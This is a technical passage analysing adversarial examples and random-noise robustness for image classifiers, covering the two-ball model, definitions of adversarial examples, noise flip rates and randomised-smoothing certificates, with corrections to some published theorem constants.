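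For γ = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the formula guarantees only 38%. The true figure for uniform data is 97.5%, because the root-mean-square difference between the heights of two random points is 0.0255, about half the margin. For γ = 0.1, the guarantee rises to 95.8%.

Researchers had found such perturbations in real networks years before. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single small vector that made a state-of-the-art network mislabel most natural images. The same vector worked well against other networks. A later review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), defines a vector as universal if its norm stays below a fixed limit and it changes the network's answer for at least a stated share of images, called the fooling rate.

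According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), about 2,000 training images are enough to find a universal perturbation with a fooling rate of at least 50%, and one later method uses no images at all. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often just make out a distortion of 4%, which is why the discoverers of these perturbations called them "quasi-imperceptible".

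The two-ball model explains part of this. If the gradients at different images agree, then in high dimension a single length works for nearly all the images, and one image is enough to learn the direction. But the gradients agree in the model because its boundary is assumed to be flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took their result as evidence that the boundaries of real networks have strong geometric correlations from one image to another, and Theorem 8 does not explain those correlations.

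Universality in the model is also weaker than the universality observed. A step that pushes ball 0 across the boundary pushes ball 1 further away from it, so no single vector can make the classifier mislabel much more than half of the data. A network with many labels doesn't have this limit, since one vector could move most images into the region of some other label. The model also contains only one classifier, so it can't explain why a vector computed on one network works on another.

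### Whether the attack changes the true class

Shifting ball 0 by 2ε along the first axis, from −ε to +ε, moves it exactly onto ball 1. If the data are uniform, the shifted points are indistinguishable from real members of class 1, and the classifier correctly labels 99.7% of them 1. A step of 0.1 in this model is therefore less an attack than a change of class, like replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

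The shortest successful attacks are about half as long, and about 95% of them end outside both balls. The other 5% end in the region that the balls share, where the two labels are equally likely. A typical point lies about 0.0003 below the surface of its own ball, and the direction of attack is nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre to the point. Moving 0.05 in that direction increases the distance from the centre to about 1.001, just outside the ball.

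The model draws no data from outside the balls and defines no true label there. Calling the classifier wrong about such a point therefore requires a further assumption about the correct label. For photographs, people supply the label by looking at the altered picture and still seeing a cat, but the model has no equivalent of this human judgment.

For uniform data, no boundary can protect more than half of the points against steps of length ε, whatever shape it takes outside the balls. Suppose we pair each point of ball 0 with the point of ball 1 that lies 2ε away along the first axis. The midpoint is at distance ε from both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of the pair. The flat boundary already achieves the best possible result at this distance. Against steps of 0.1, a classifier that always outputs 0 would do better than the flat boundary, since it is right about half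 of the data and no attack can change its output. The vulnerability in this model comes from the closeness of the classes, not from a mistake in training.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether these steps count as attacks depends on what we compare the classifier's new answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, used this comparison to sort the definitions in the literature into three types. The table applies each type to the two-ball classifier.

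| Definition | The new answer must differ from | Step just past the boundary | Shift of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the old answer | an attack | an attack |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original point | an attack | an attack |
| Error region | the true label of the altered point | undefined for about 95% of points | not an attack for 99.7% of points |

Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, which doesn't require knowing the true label. Theorem 5 uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's output after the step with the label the point had before it. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input.

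The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. It has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, because it classifies every point correctly, but it can have many under the other two, wherever inputs lie close to a true boundary between classes.

They agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the step is too small to change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice matters little in practice. That seems right for imperceptible changes to photographs. It is less safe to assume in a theorem, where a step can be small compared with the distance between two random points and still be large enough to cross from one class to another.

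Diochnos and colleagues give an example in which the definitions give different results. The inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and both the true answer and the classifier's answer are "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true answer depends on two bits, while the classifier has learned to check those two and 18 others. A random string has on average ten zeros among the classifier's 20 bits, so changing its answer to "yes" takes about ten changes. To make the classifier wrong, an attacker needs to set only the two relevant bits to 1, which takes one change on average. The true answer is then "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" because at least one of its other 18 bits is almost always 0. This classifier is therefore about ten times as robust by prediction change as by error region.

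### Attacks that keep the true label

A stricter standard counts only attacks that change the classifier's answer without changing the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out how common these attacks are when the classifier and the rule that sets the correct answer are both linear. The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

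In the basic setting, the true label depends on a score, the dot product of the input with a list of true weights. The classifier learns its own weights from data. A consistent attack must flip the classifier's answer without changing the true score, so it must be perpendicular to the true weights. The attacker can therefore exploit only the part of the classifier's weights that is perpendicular to the true ones. In the Euclidean norm, a consistent attack exists if its maximum permitted length, multiplied by the length of that perpendicular part, is at least the size of the classifier's score. If the two lists of weights point in the same direction, the perpendicular part is zero and no consistent attack exists.

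The ideal two-ball classifier is in exactly that position if x₁ counts as the true score, because all of its shortest attacks change x₁ and so none is consistent. If the boundary is tilted so that the classifier's unit weight vector has a component of 0.8 along the first axis and 0.6 in some perpendicular direction, the centres are 0.04 from the boundary instead of 0.05, and accuracy falls from 99.7% to 98.7%. The shortest attack on a typical point then has length 0.04. A consistent attack, which leaves x₁ unchanged, has to be longer, about 0.04/0.6 or 0.067, but it exists for most points. The tilt therefore gives the classifier a real flaw that an attacker can exploit, yet lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

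Vilucchio and colleagues derive the exact share of inputs with a consistent attack for Gaussian data. In the simplest case each coordinate has variance 1/n, so that inputs have a length of about 1, and the true boundary passes through the middle of the data with no gap between the classes. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the classifier's. The share of inputs that have a consistent attack of length δ is

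2Φ(δ√n·√(1 − m²)) − 1

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal number is below s. For n = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, the share is 98% if m = 0.5, 77% if m = 0.9 and 30% if m = 0.99. At n = 150,528 it is over 99% even for m = 0.99, though such a classifier mislabels only 4.5% of unaltered inputs. High dimension therefore makes label-preserving attacks common as well, provided that the classifier has not found the true direction exactly.

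More data brings the two directions closer together, but m stays below 1 under the assumptions of Vilucchio and colleagues. If the true weights can take any value in a continuous range, even the best possible estimate from a finite number of examples per dimension has a small error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. If most of the true weights are zero, or if they can take only a few values, exact recovery can become possible with enough data.

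They also asked whether it helps to give the classifier more parameters than it needs. With more parameters, the total error under consistent attack went down over the range they plotted, but the share of correct answers that an attack could turn into errors went up slightly. Their formulas show both trends reversing in the limit of extremely many parameters. The analysis covers only linear classifiers on idealised data, although a small trained network showed similar trends. Its measure also somewhat understates the danger, because a perturbation can change the true score a little without changing the true label.

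### Boundaries that are not flat

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Sutton and colleagues let the boundary rise above or dip below a flat plane by an amount that varies along the plane. They also drop every assumption about how the data are distributed. One would then have to know or measure only how far the boundary departs from the plane near the data and how far the data are from the plane.

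Theorem 9 gives a lower bound on the accuracy on one class. For any α, the classifier labels a point correctly if the boundary there is within α of the plane and the point is more than α from the plane on its class's side. The accuracy is therefore at least the share of points where the boundary is within α of the plane, minus the share that are not more than α from the plane on that side. Theorem 11 similarly bounds the share of points that can be attacked. A step of length δ straight towards the plane can change a point's label if the boundary there is within α of the plane and the point is less than δ − α from the plane.

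Suppose the data are uniform in a ball whose centre is 0.05 from the plane, with n = 3,072, and the boundary stays within 0.02 of the plane. The classifier then gets at least 95% of the points right, and at least 95% are vulnerable to an attack of length 0.1. If the boundary strays further than 0.02 at one point in 20, both guarantees drop to about 90%. If it can stray by 0.05, the centre's distance from the plane, they drop to 50% and the theorems guarantee little. The argument therefore still works for a curved boundary, as long as its bumps are small compared with the centre's distance from the plane.

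These figures are conservative because Theorem 11 covers only steps perpendicular to the plane. A bump may bring the boundary closer to a point in some other direction, so the shortest attack can be shorter than the theorem implies.

When the boundary bends, it is harder to guarantee that a perturbation works on a whole class, because sideways movement takes each point to a place where the boundary may be higher or lower. If the boundary's slope is at most L, its height can change by up to Lδ over a perturbation of length δ. For the uniform ball, Sutton and colleagues guarantee a probability above one in four that a perturbation carries over from one point to another only if it pushes the first point past the boundary by more than 2(Lδ + α). With a slope of 0.1, a length of 0.1 and an allowance α of 0.02, this threshold is 0.06, which is more than the typical distance from the data to the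 plane.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies separately to each boundary between a point's own class and a neighbouring class. Sutton and colleagues expect it to hold wherever the number of classes that meet is small compared with the number of dimensions. They leave open the case where many classes meet, but expect such regions to take up so little of the space that data rarely fall there.

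## Predicting how often random noise changes the answer

A random step must be much longer than ε to have a substantial chance of crossing a flat boundary, and the cap formulas give that chance for a step of any length.

### One point near a flat boundary

Take a point at distance ε from a flat boundary and draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it, where δ is larger than ε. The noisy points that get the other label fill the part of this ball beyond the boundary, which is a cap. Dividing all lengths by δ turns the noise ball into a unit ball and puts the boundary at height ε/δ. By the cap bound, the chance that the noise changes the answer is therefore at most

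½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

This is Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues. It needs no assumption about the data, because it concerns a single fixed point.

The distribution of one coordinate gives a closer estimate. Noise from the ball moves the point towards or away from the boundary by a nearly Gaussian amount with standard deviation δ/√n. The chance of crossing is then about

1 − Φ(ε√n/δ)

where Φ(s) is again the probability that a standard normal number is below s.

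Suppose n = 3,072 and the noise reaches five times as far as the shortest attack. The bound is 3 × 10⁻²⁸, the Gaussian estimate is 7 × 10⁻²⁹, and the cap's exact share of the ball is 2 × 10⁻²⁹. On average, it would take more than 10²⁷ draws of such noise to change the label once, whereas in two dimensions 37% of draws change it.

The table gives the chance of crossing for longer noise.

| Radius of the noise ball | n = 784 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
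|---|---|---|---|
| 5ε | 1 in 130 million | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | practically 0% |
| 10ε | 0.25% | 1 in 70 million | practically 0% |
| 24ε | 12% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 50ε | 29% | 13% | practically 0% |
| 167ε | 43% | 37% | 1% |

Since Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, 1% of draws cross the boundary when δ/ε is √n/2.33. This ratio is 12 for an MNIST digit, 24 for a small colour image and 167 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The chance of crossing cannot exceed 50% at any radius, because at least half of the noise ball lies on the point's own side of the boundary.

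For Gaussian noise, the formula is exact in every dimension. The component of the noise towards the boundary is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the chance of crossing is 1 − Φ(ε/σ). Substituting σ = δ/√n, where δ is the typical length of the noise, gives the estimate for the ball.

### When the data point is random too

In the two-ball model, the points differ in their distance from the boundary, and a few start on the wrong side. Theorem 6 of Sutton and colleagues covers this case. It bounds the chance that a random point has the wrong label after random noise from a ball of radius δ:

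A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

The proof splits the distance ε into two parts, t and ε − t. A point ends up on the wrong side only if its height towards the boundary and the movement from the noise add up to more than ε. For that to happen, the noise must contribute more than t or the point's height must exceed ε − t. In the first case the noise vector lies in a cap of the noise ball, and in the second the point lies in a cap of the data ball. Choosing t = εδ/(1 + δ) makes the bounds for the two caps equal, and adding them gives the theorem.

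Because the proof counts the two events separately, the bound is loose. For uniform data, the point's height has a standard deviation of about 1/√n and the noise adds an independent movement of about δ/√n. Independent variations add by their squares, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + δ²)/√n, and the chance of a wrong label is about

1 − Φ(ε√n/√(1 + δ²))

The theorem has 1 + δ where this estimate has √(1 + δ²), which makes a large difference in an exponent. For ε = 0.05, the table gives the estimate, followed in brackets by the bound from Theorem 6 with A = 1.

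| Noise radius δ | n = 3,072 | n = 10,000 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36% (8.5%) | below 0.001% (0.03%) | practically 0% |
| 1 | 2.5% (38%) | 0.02% (4.4%) | practically 0% |
| 2.5 | 15% (73%) | 3.2% (36%) | practically 0% |
| 5 | 29% (90%) | 16% (71%) | 0.007% (0.5%) |

At n = 3,072, noise with a radius of 0.25, five times the distance from a ball's centre to the boundary, raises the share of points the classifier mislabels only from 0.28% to 0.36%. The noise typically moves a point just 0.0045 towards or away from the boundary, so it affects only the few points that were almost on it.

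The case δ = 2.5 is less reassuring. At the dimension of a 32 by 32 colour image, about one noisy point in seven gets the wrong label, and the error rate does not fall below 1% until n is about 15,700. Sutton and colleagues simulated this case with 10,000 points and described the chance of an error as very small in high dimensions, but how high the dimension must be depends on both ε and δ. (They call this noise 50 times the distance between the balls' centres. It is 25 times that distance, and 50 times the distance from a centre to the boundary.)

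### Fixed length or fixed size per pixel

All these error rates fall towards zero as n grows because the noise has a fixed total length δ. A larger n spreads that length over more perpendicular directions, so the movement towards the boundary shrinks like δ/√n. If the noise instead has a fixed standard deviation σ in every coordinate, it moves the point by about σ towards or away from the boundary, whatever n is.

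If a point is 0.05 from the boundary, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 per coordinate pushes it across 16% of the time, whether the dimension n is 3, 3,072 or 150,528. The total length of the noise does grow, from about 2.8 at n = 3,072 to 19.4 at n = 150,528. Random points in the two-ball model behave similarly, with an error rate of 17% at n = 3,072 that approaches 16% as n grows. Sutton and colleagues therefore warn that the bound in Theorem 6 may not go to zero if the maximum norm of the noise is fixed.

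Noise with a fixed σ per pixel can change the answer less often in a larger image, because the distance ε to the boundary can grow with the number of pixels. Suppose we double the width and height of an image by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones, and the classifier averages each block and then proceeds as before. The distance to the boundary doubles, so with the same σ, a crossing rate of 16% drops to 2.3%. The shortest attack is also twice as long, but it is spread over four times as many pixels, so it changes each pixel by the same amount as before and is no easier to see.

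For a flat boundary, the crossing rate depends on the distance to the boundary divided by the standard deviation of the noise in one direction. Whether noise becomes harmless in high dimension therefore depends on how both quantities change with n.

Measuring attacks and noise by the maximum norm also changes the comparison. The shortest attack on a linear classifier is then the sign-based one, as Bastounis and colleagues prove. Its advantage over changes of the same size with random signs is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean norm. At n = 3,072, this ratio is 55 if all the weights are the same size and about 44 if they point in a random direction. If the classifier depends on a single pixel, the advantage disappears, because a random change to that pixel has the right sign half the time.

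### How much longer noise has to be

Several years before the two-ball model, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved how noise and attacks compare for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They fixed an acceptable flip rate p, the share of random perturbations that change the answer. They then defined the tolerance to noise at a point as the largest radius at which perturbations drawn from the surface of a sphere around the point change the answer no more often than p. They averaged this radius over the data and compared it with the average distance to the boundary.

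For any linear classifier and any p below 1/12, they proved that the ratio of the two averages lies between

√n/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √n/√(1 − 12p)

except that it can never be less than 1. For p = 1% these limits are 0.31√n and 1.07√n, or 17 and 59 at n = 3,072. The Gaussian estimate puts the ratio at 0.43√n, or 24. For a flat boundary, this ratio is the same at every point, near or far, so averaging over the data does not hide any exceptions.

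The ratio is large only because the definition lets noise change the answer with probability p. If p is zero, the noise must never reach the boundary, and the two radii are equal. But the ratio stays large even when p is extremely small. At n = 3,072 and a p of one in a billion, noise can still be about nine times as long as the shortest attack.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with artificial square images in two classes. Images in one class contain a vertical line and have every pixel slightly brightened, while those in the other contain a horizontal line and have every pixel slightly darkened. A linear classifier labels every image correctly from brightness alone, by adding up the pixel values. The researchers chose the difference in brightness so that every image was 0.1 from the boundary, regardless of the number of pixels. For images of 50 by 50 pixels, an attacker needs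 to change each pixel by only 0.002. By their lower bound, noise must be at least 15 times as long as the attack to change 1% of the answers, and the Gaussian estimate is about 21 times. In this case, passing the noise test is not evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise lines.

### Searching within a random subspace

Some attackers can do more than add random noise but cannot search every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) models them by picking a random flat subspace of m dimensions through the data point and finding the shortest step within it that changes the answer. For a flat boundary, that step is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest attack in the whole n-dimensional space.

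The unit vector pointing straight at the boundary has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/n of that sum, so the part of the vector inside the subspace has a length of about √(m/n). A step in the direction of that part approaches the boundary at about √(m/n) of the full rate, so it must be about √(n/m) times as long as a step straight at the boundary. With 1% of the dimensions to search (about 31 when n = 3,072), the attacker needs a step only about 10 times the minimum.

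This result applies to searching within the subspace, not to noise drawn at random from it. A random direction in a random subspace is a random direction in the whole space, so restricting the noise in this way leaves the flip rate practically unchanged. The flip rate rises if the subspace contains the direction of the attack. Noise from a ball of radius δ in those m dimensions then moves the point by about δ/√m towards or away from the boundary. For m = 31, a radius of about 2.5 times the length of the attack, instead of 24 times, is enough for the noise to cross the boundary 1% of the time.

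The 2016 theorem also bounds how far the ratio can deviate from √(n/m). With m = 250 dimensions to search and 1,000 classes, the ratio is between 0.82 and 1.29 times √(n/m) with at least 95% probability. For a single random direction (m = 1), the bounds are much wider because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

Fawzi and colleagues then allowed the boundary to curve. They measured its curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, and took R to be the smallest such radius over all points. Over a sideways distance s, the boundary can rise or fall by about s²/(2R). An attacker confined to m dimensions has to move about ε√(n/m) sideways, so the boundary can shift by about ε²n/(2mR). This is small compared with ε only if R is much larger than εn/m. The theorem requires R to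 be at least 5εn/m, multiplied by a constant near 1 for large m. Under that condition, the √(n/m) rule still holds, with somewhat wider limits.

For n = 3,072 and m = 250, allowing a 5% chance of failure in each of the underlying estimates, R must be at least 79 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, the constant is very large, so R must be about 17 million times that distance. The theorem therefore supports the claim about limited searches much better than the claim about pure noise, though its condition is sufficient and may be far stricter than necessary.

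Fawzi and colleagues checked the rule on four trained networks: two small ones for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs), and two larger ones for ImageNet photographs. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the shortest step they could find in a random subspace with the shortest they could find anywhere. When m was 1% of n, the average ratio was between 10.4 and 11, where the rule predicts 10. The agreement was at least as good for larger subspaces. These tests did not go down to m = 1, and the search method only approximates the shortest steps, so they support the rule for searches limited to a random subspace but don't confirm the curvature condition. The team could not measure the curvature as they had defined it, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met.

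In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. Adding a faint mixture of these words made a network label the image "pineapple", although a viewer could not tell the altered image from the original.

### Two classes that touch

In the two-ball model, setting ε to zero puts one ball on top of the other, and the classifier can only guess. To study two classes that touch without overlapping, Sutton and colleagues cut a unit ball in half along the slice x₁ = 0 and made each half a class. They moved the halves apart so that each flat face was a distance ε from the boundary. The classifier labels every point correctly, even if ε is zero. Most points of a half-ball lie close to its flat face, so short attacks work on nearly all points. With no gap and n = 3,072, a step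 of 0.05 is enough to change the label of 99.4% of points.

Without the gap, random noise of a fixed length also changes many answers, and its success does not fade in high dimension. A point's distance from the boundary is now about 1/√n, and noise of length δ moves it by about δ/√n. Both shrink at the same rate, so the chance of a flip approaches a constant:

arctan(δ)/π

We can derive this by plotting the point's height on one axis and the change in height caused by the noise, divided by δ, on the other. In high dimension, both are nearly Gaussian with the same spread, so the plotted pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The answer flips when the noise carries the point across the boundary. These flips occupy two opposite wedges of the plot, each with an angle of arctan(δ), so together they take up 2 arctan(δ) of the full 2π.

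With no gap between the classes, the limit is 1.6% for δ = 0.05, 25% for δ = 1 and 38% for δ = 2.5. With a gap (ε = 0.05) and δ = 2.5, the flip rate is about 8% at n = 3,072 and 1.2% at n = 10,000, compared with 38% at both sizes without one. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss the vulnerability because of the margin between the classes. The margin also prevents any step shorter than ε from changing an answer.

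That conclusion depends on keeping the noise length fixed while the points move closer to the boundary. At n = 3,072 with no gap, half of the points are within 0.012 of the boundary, so noise of length 0.25 is more than 20 times as long as the shortest attack on them. If a tester scaled the noise to five times each point's distance from the boundary, Theorem 1 would apply to every point, and the flip rate would again be 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Removing the gap therefore makes the classifier fail a fixed-length noise test, but at each point an attack still needs a far shorter step than noise does to change the answer.

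Two of the published formulas for this model need correcting. Theorem 19 bounds the chance of a flip by

¼(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

When δ = 1, the point's height and the noise's movement have the same distribution. They point in opposite directions half the time, and independently of that, the noise is larger half the time, so the flip rate is exactly ¼ in every dimension. Longer noise gives a higher rate, which contradicts this bound, since with no gap it would limit the rate to ¼. The proof adds two equal integrals, one for each half-ball, but includes the bound for only one of them. The correct factor is ½, which also follows from Theorem 1 because every point is at least ε from the boundary.

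Theorem 20 has a similar slip. It gives a lower limit on the flip rate when there is no gap and n grows without end. For any share p of the points, it combines the chance of picking a point close to the boundary with the chance that the noise carries that point across:

2p(1 − Φ(√(2|ln(1 − p)|)/δ))

One may choose p to maximize this. The proof divides the volume of a cap by that of half a ball instead of the whole ball, so the leading 2p should be p. As printed, the formula exceeds the true limit once δ is above about 2.5. For δ = 10 it would guarantee a flip rate of 77%, although noise can never change more than half of the answers on average. The corrected formula still proves the main point, that the flip rate stays above zero in every dimension.

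### Noise near a curved boundary

Theorem 14 extends the result about random noise to the curved boundaries of the general model, where the boundary rises and dips around a flat plane with a slope of at most L. Moving a point sideways, parallel to that plane, doesn't change its distance from a flat boundary, but a sloping boundary can rise towards the point by up to L times the distance moved. In high dimension, nearly the whole length of random noise is sideways, so noise of length δ can reduce the point's distance from the boundary by as much as Lδ through sideways movement alone.

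The theorem adds up three ways in which a noisy point can get the wrong label:

- The boundary at that point strays from the plane by more than some allowance α.
- The point starts too close to the plane, within α + t√(1 + L²) of it or already on the wrong side. The square root is there because the nearest point of a sloping boundary need not be straight ahead.
- The point starts further away, but the noise covers the remaining t − Lδ in the direct line.

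The last of these has probability at most ½(1 − (t/δ − L)²)^(n/2), by the cap bound. One can choose α and t to minimize the total, with t between Lδ and δ.

The value of t must be larger than Lδ to keep the cap small, but small enough that few points lie within about t of the plane. If the data fill a ball whose centre is ε from the plane, both conditions can hold only if L is well below ε/δ. For ε = 0.05, the slope can be at most about 0.2 with noise of length 0.25, and about 0.02 with noise of length 2.5.

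Suppose the noise has length 0.25, the slope is at most 0.05 and the boundary stays within 0.005 of the plane. At n = 150,528, the theorem guarantees that noise produces a wrong label less than once in ten trillion tries. At n = 3,072, it guarantees only that the rate is below about 14%, compared with 0.36% for a flat boundary. If the slope can be as large as 0.2, the theorem's upper bound on the rate is above 50% in any dimension.

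These guarantees assume that the boundary slopes towards the noisy point as steeply as it can. If the boundary's bumps are unrelated to the direction of the noise, the true error rate could be much lower. If the slope can exceed 1, t must equal δ, and the theorem then covers only points too far from the boundary for the noise to reach it.

The slope and curvature conditions of Fawzi and colleagues both apply to the boundary's shape over the full length of the noise. If the shortest attack has length 0.05, it depends only on the boundary within 0.05 of the image. At n = 3,072, noise that crosses a flat boundary 1% of the time is 24 times as long and runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary, so its flip rate depends on parts of the boundary far outside that radius.

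## Using noise to estimate, certify or improve robustness

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Gaussian noise crosses a flat boundary with probability 1 − Φ(ε/σ), so a tester who measures how often the answer changes can work back to the distance. If noise with standard deviation σ changes the answer in a share p of draws, a flat boundary lies at

ε = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so a standard normal number falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the classifier's boundary is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the image in three dimensions but 5.5 away in 3,072 dimensions, more than 20 times as far as the nearest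 error.

If the label stays the same on 2,000 random noisy copies of an image, we can be 95% confident that p, the probability that noise changes it, is below 0.15%. If the boundary is also flat, it is at least 2.97σ away, so for σ = 0.1 no attack shorter than about 0.30 can succeed. A boundary that isn't flat can be much closer. For example, if the network gives a wrong label throughout a ball of radius 0.01 whose nearest point is 0.05 from the image, practically no noisy copy would land in that ball in 3,072 dimensions, and we would overstate the safe distance sixfold.

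Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted distance. In most cases, σ and the distance to the error were related roughly as they would be for a flat boundary. However, they plotted medians over groups of 50 images and searched only up to a distance of 1, so the agreement applies to typical images with nearby errors.

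For a single image, the distance to the nearest error can differ greatly from the prediction. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.19. An attack allowed to produce any label reached "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance. In a second example, 0.21% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image were labelled "frog" at σ = 0.04, and the attack found an error at 0.159. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate, but the published prediction is 0.081, which would correspond to a rate of 2.1%.

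### What errors in noise prove

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that needs no assumption about the boundary. Let E be the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose that a share p of an image's noisy copies, less than half, falls in E. If we add every point within distance r of E, the enlarged set contains at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

of the noisy copies. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved this in the 1970s, as did Borell independently. It is the Gaussian counterpart of Lévy's inequality on the sphere. When E is everything beyond a flat boundary, enlarging it simply moves the boundary by r, and the formula is exact. Every other shape with the same p grows at least as much.

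Setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(p) makes the enlarged share one half, so for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. At the same σ, the error rate in noise would have to be below about 1 in 3.5 million for half of the copies to be more than 0.5 from any error.

This is an upper bound on the median distance to the nearest error from the *noisy* copies, not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right about every point within 5.71 of an image and wrong about everything further away. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the classifier gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, which is consistent with the inequality, but the clean image is 5.71 away. The tiny ball of errors in the previous example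 is the opposite case, where the clean image is much closer to an error than one would expect from the noise.

To compare real networks with this limit, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD and took the median distance to an error. All five networks came close to the limit. An attack can miss the nearest error, so the true medians may be smaller and the networks further from the best possible result.

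Noise tests are therefore more useful for exposing a weak defence than for approving a strong one. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reducing the number of brightness levels, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the errors. A noise test would have revealed the problem with little computation. But noise tests can also miss a real improvement. One MNIST network trained on attacked images resisted small perturbations better than before but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

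### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the label the base classifier gives most often. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed this as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest guarantee that the label frequencies allow.

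Let p now be the probability of the winning label under noise. With two classes, no perturbation shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. If there are more classes and the runner-up has probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof is based on the worst case, which is the base classifier whose majority vote changes after the shortest shift. An attacker who shifts the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. This does the most damage if the base classifier gives the other label to the points furthest in the direction of the shift, so that its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, the winning label's share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share. Since the flat case reaches this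 limit, no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

The formula is the same as the one for estimating the distance. That estimate assumed a flat boundary, but the guarantee holds for any boundary because a flat one is the worst case. It therefore applies to networks of any architecture or size.

Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, and that the certificate gives an input's true distance to that boundary. If an attack barely crosses a flat boundary, slightly more than half of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, so the majority vote gives the wrong label. Almost half of the copies still get the correct label. Sutton and colleagues' claim that adding noise to an attacked image is very unlikely to restore the correct label therefore holds only if the attack goes much further past the boundary than the noise moves the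 image back towards it. Smoothing can help when errors lie in small bumps or pockets, because too few noisy copies fall inside them to form a majority.

A tester cannot compute p exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it by sampling. If all N draws give the same label, they can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/N).

| Unanimous draws | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
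|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.3σ |

Increasing the number of draws tenfold adds only about half a σ to the certified radius at the bottom of the table. A substantially larger radius needs stronger noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show this trade-off. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

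| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so these guarantees are meaningful, but the radii are small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 1 could change one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by a third of a step.

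### Whether noise methods need exponentially many samples

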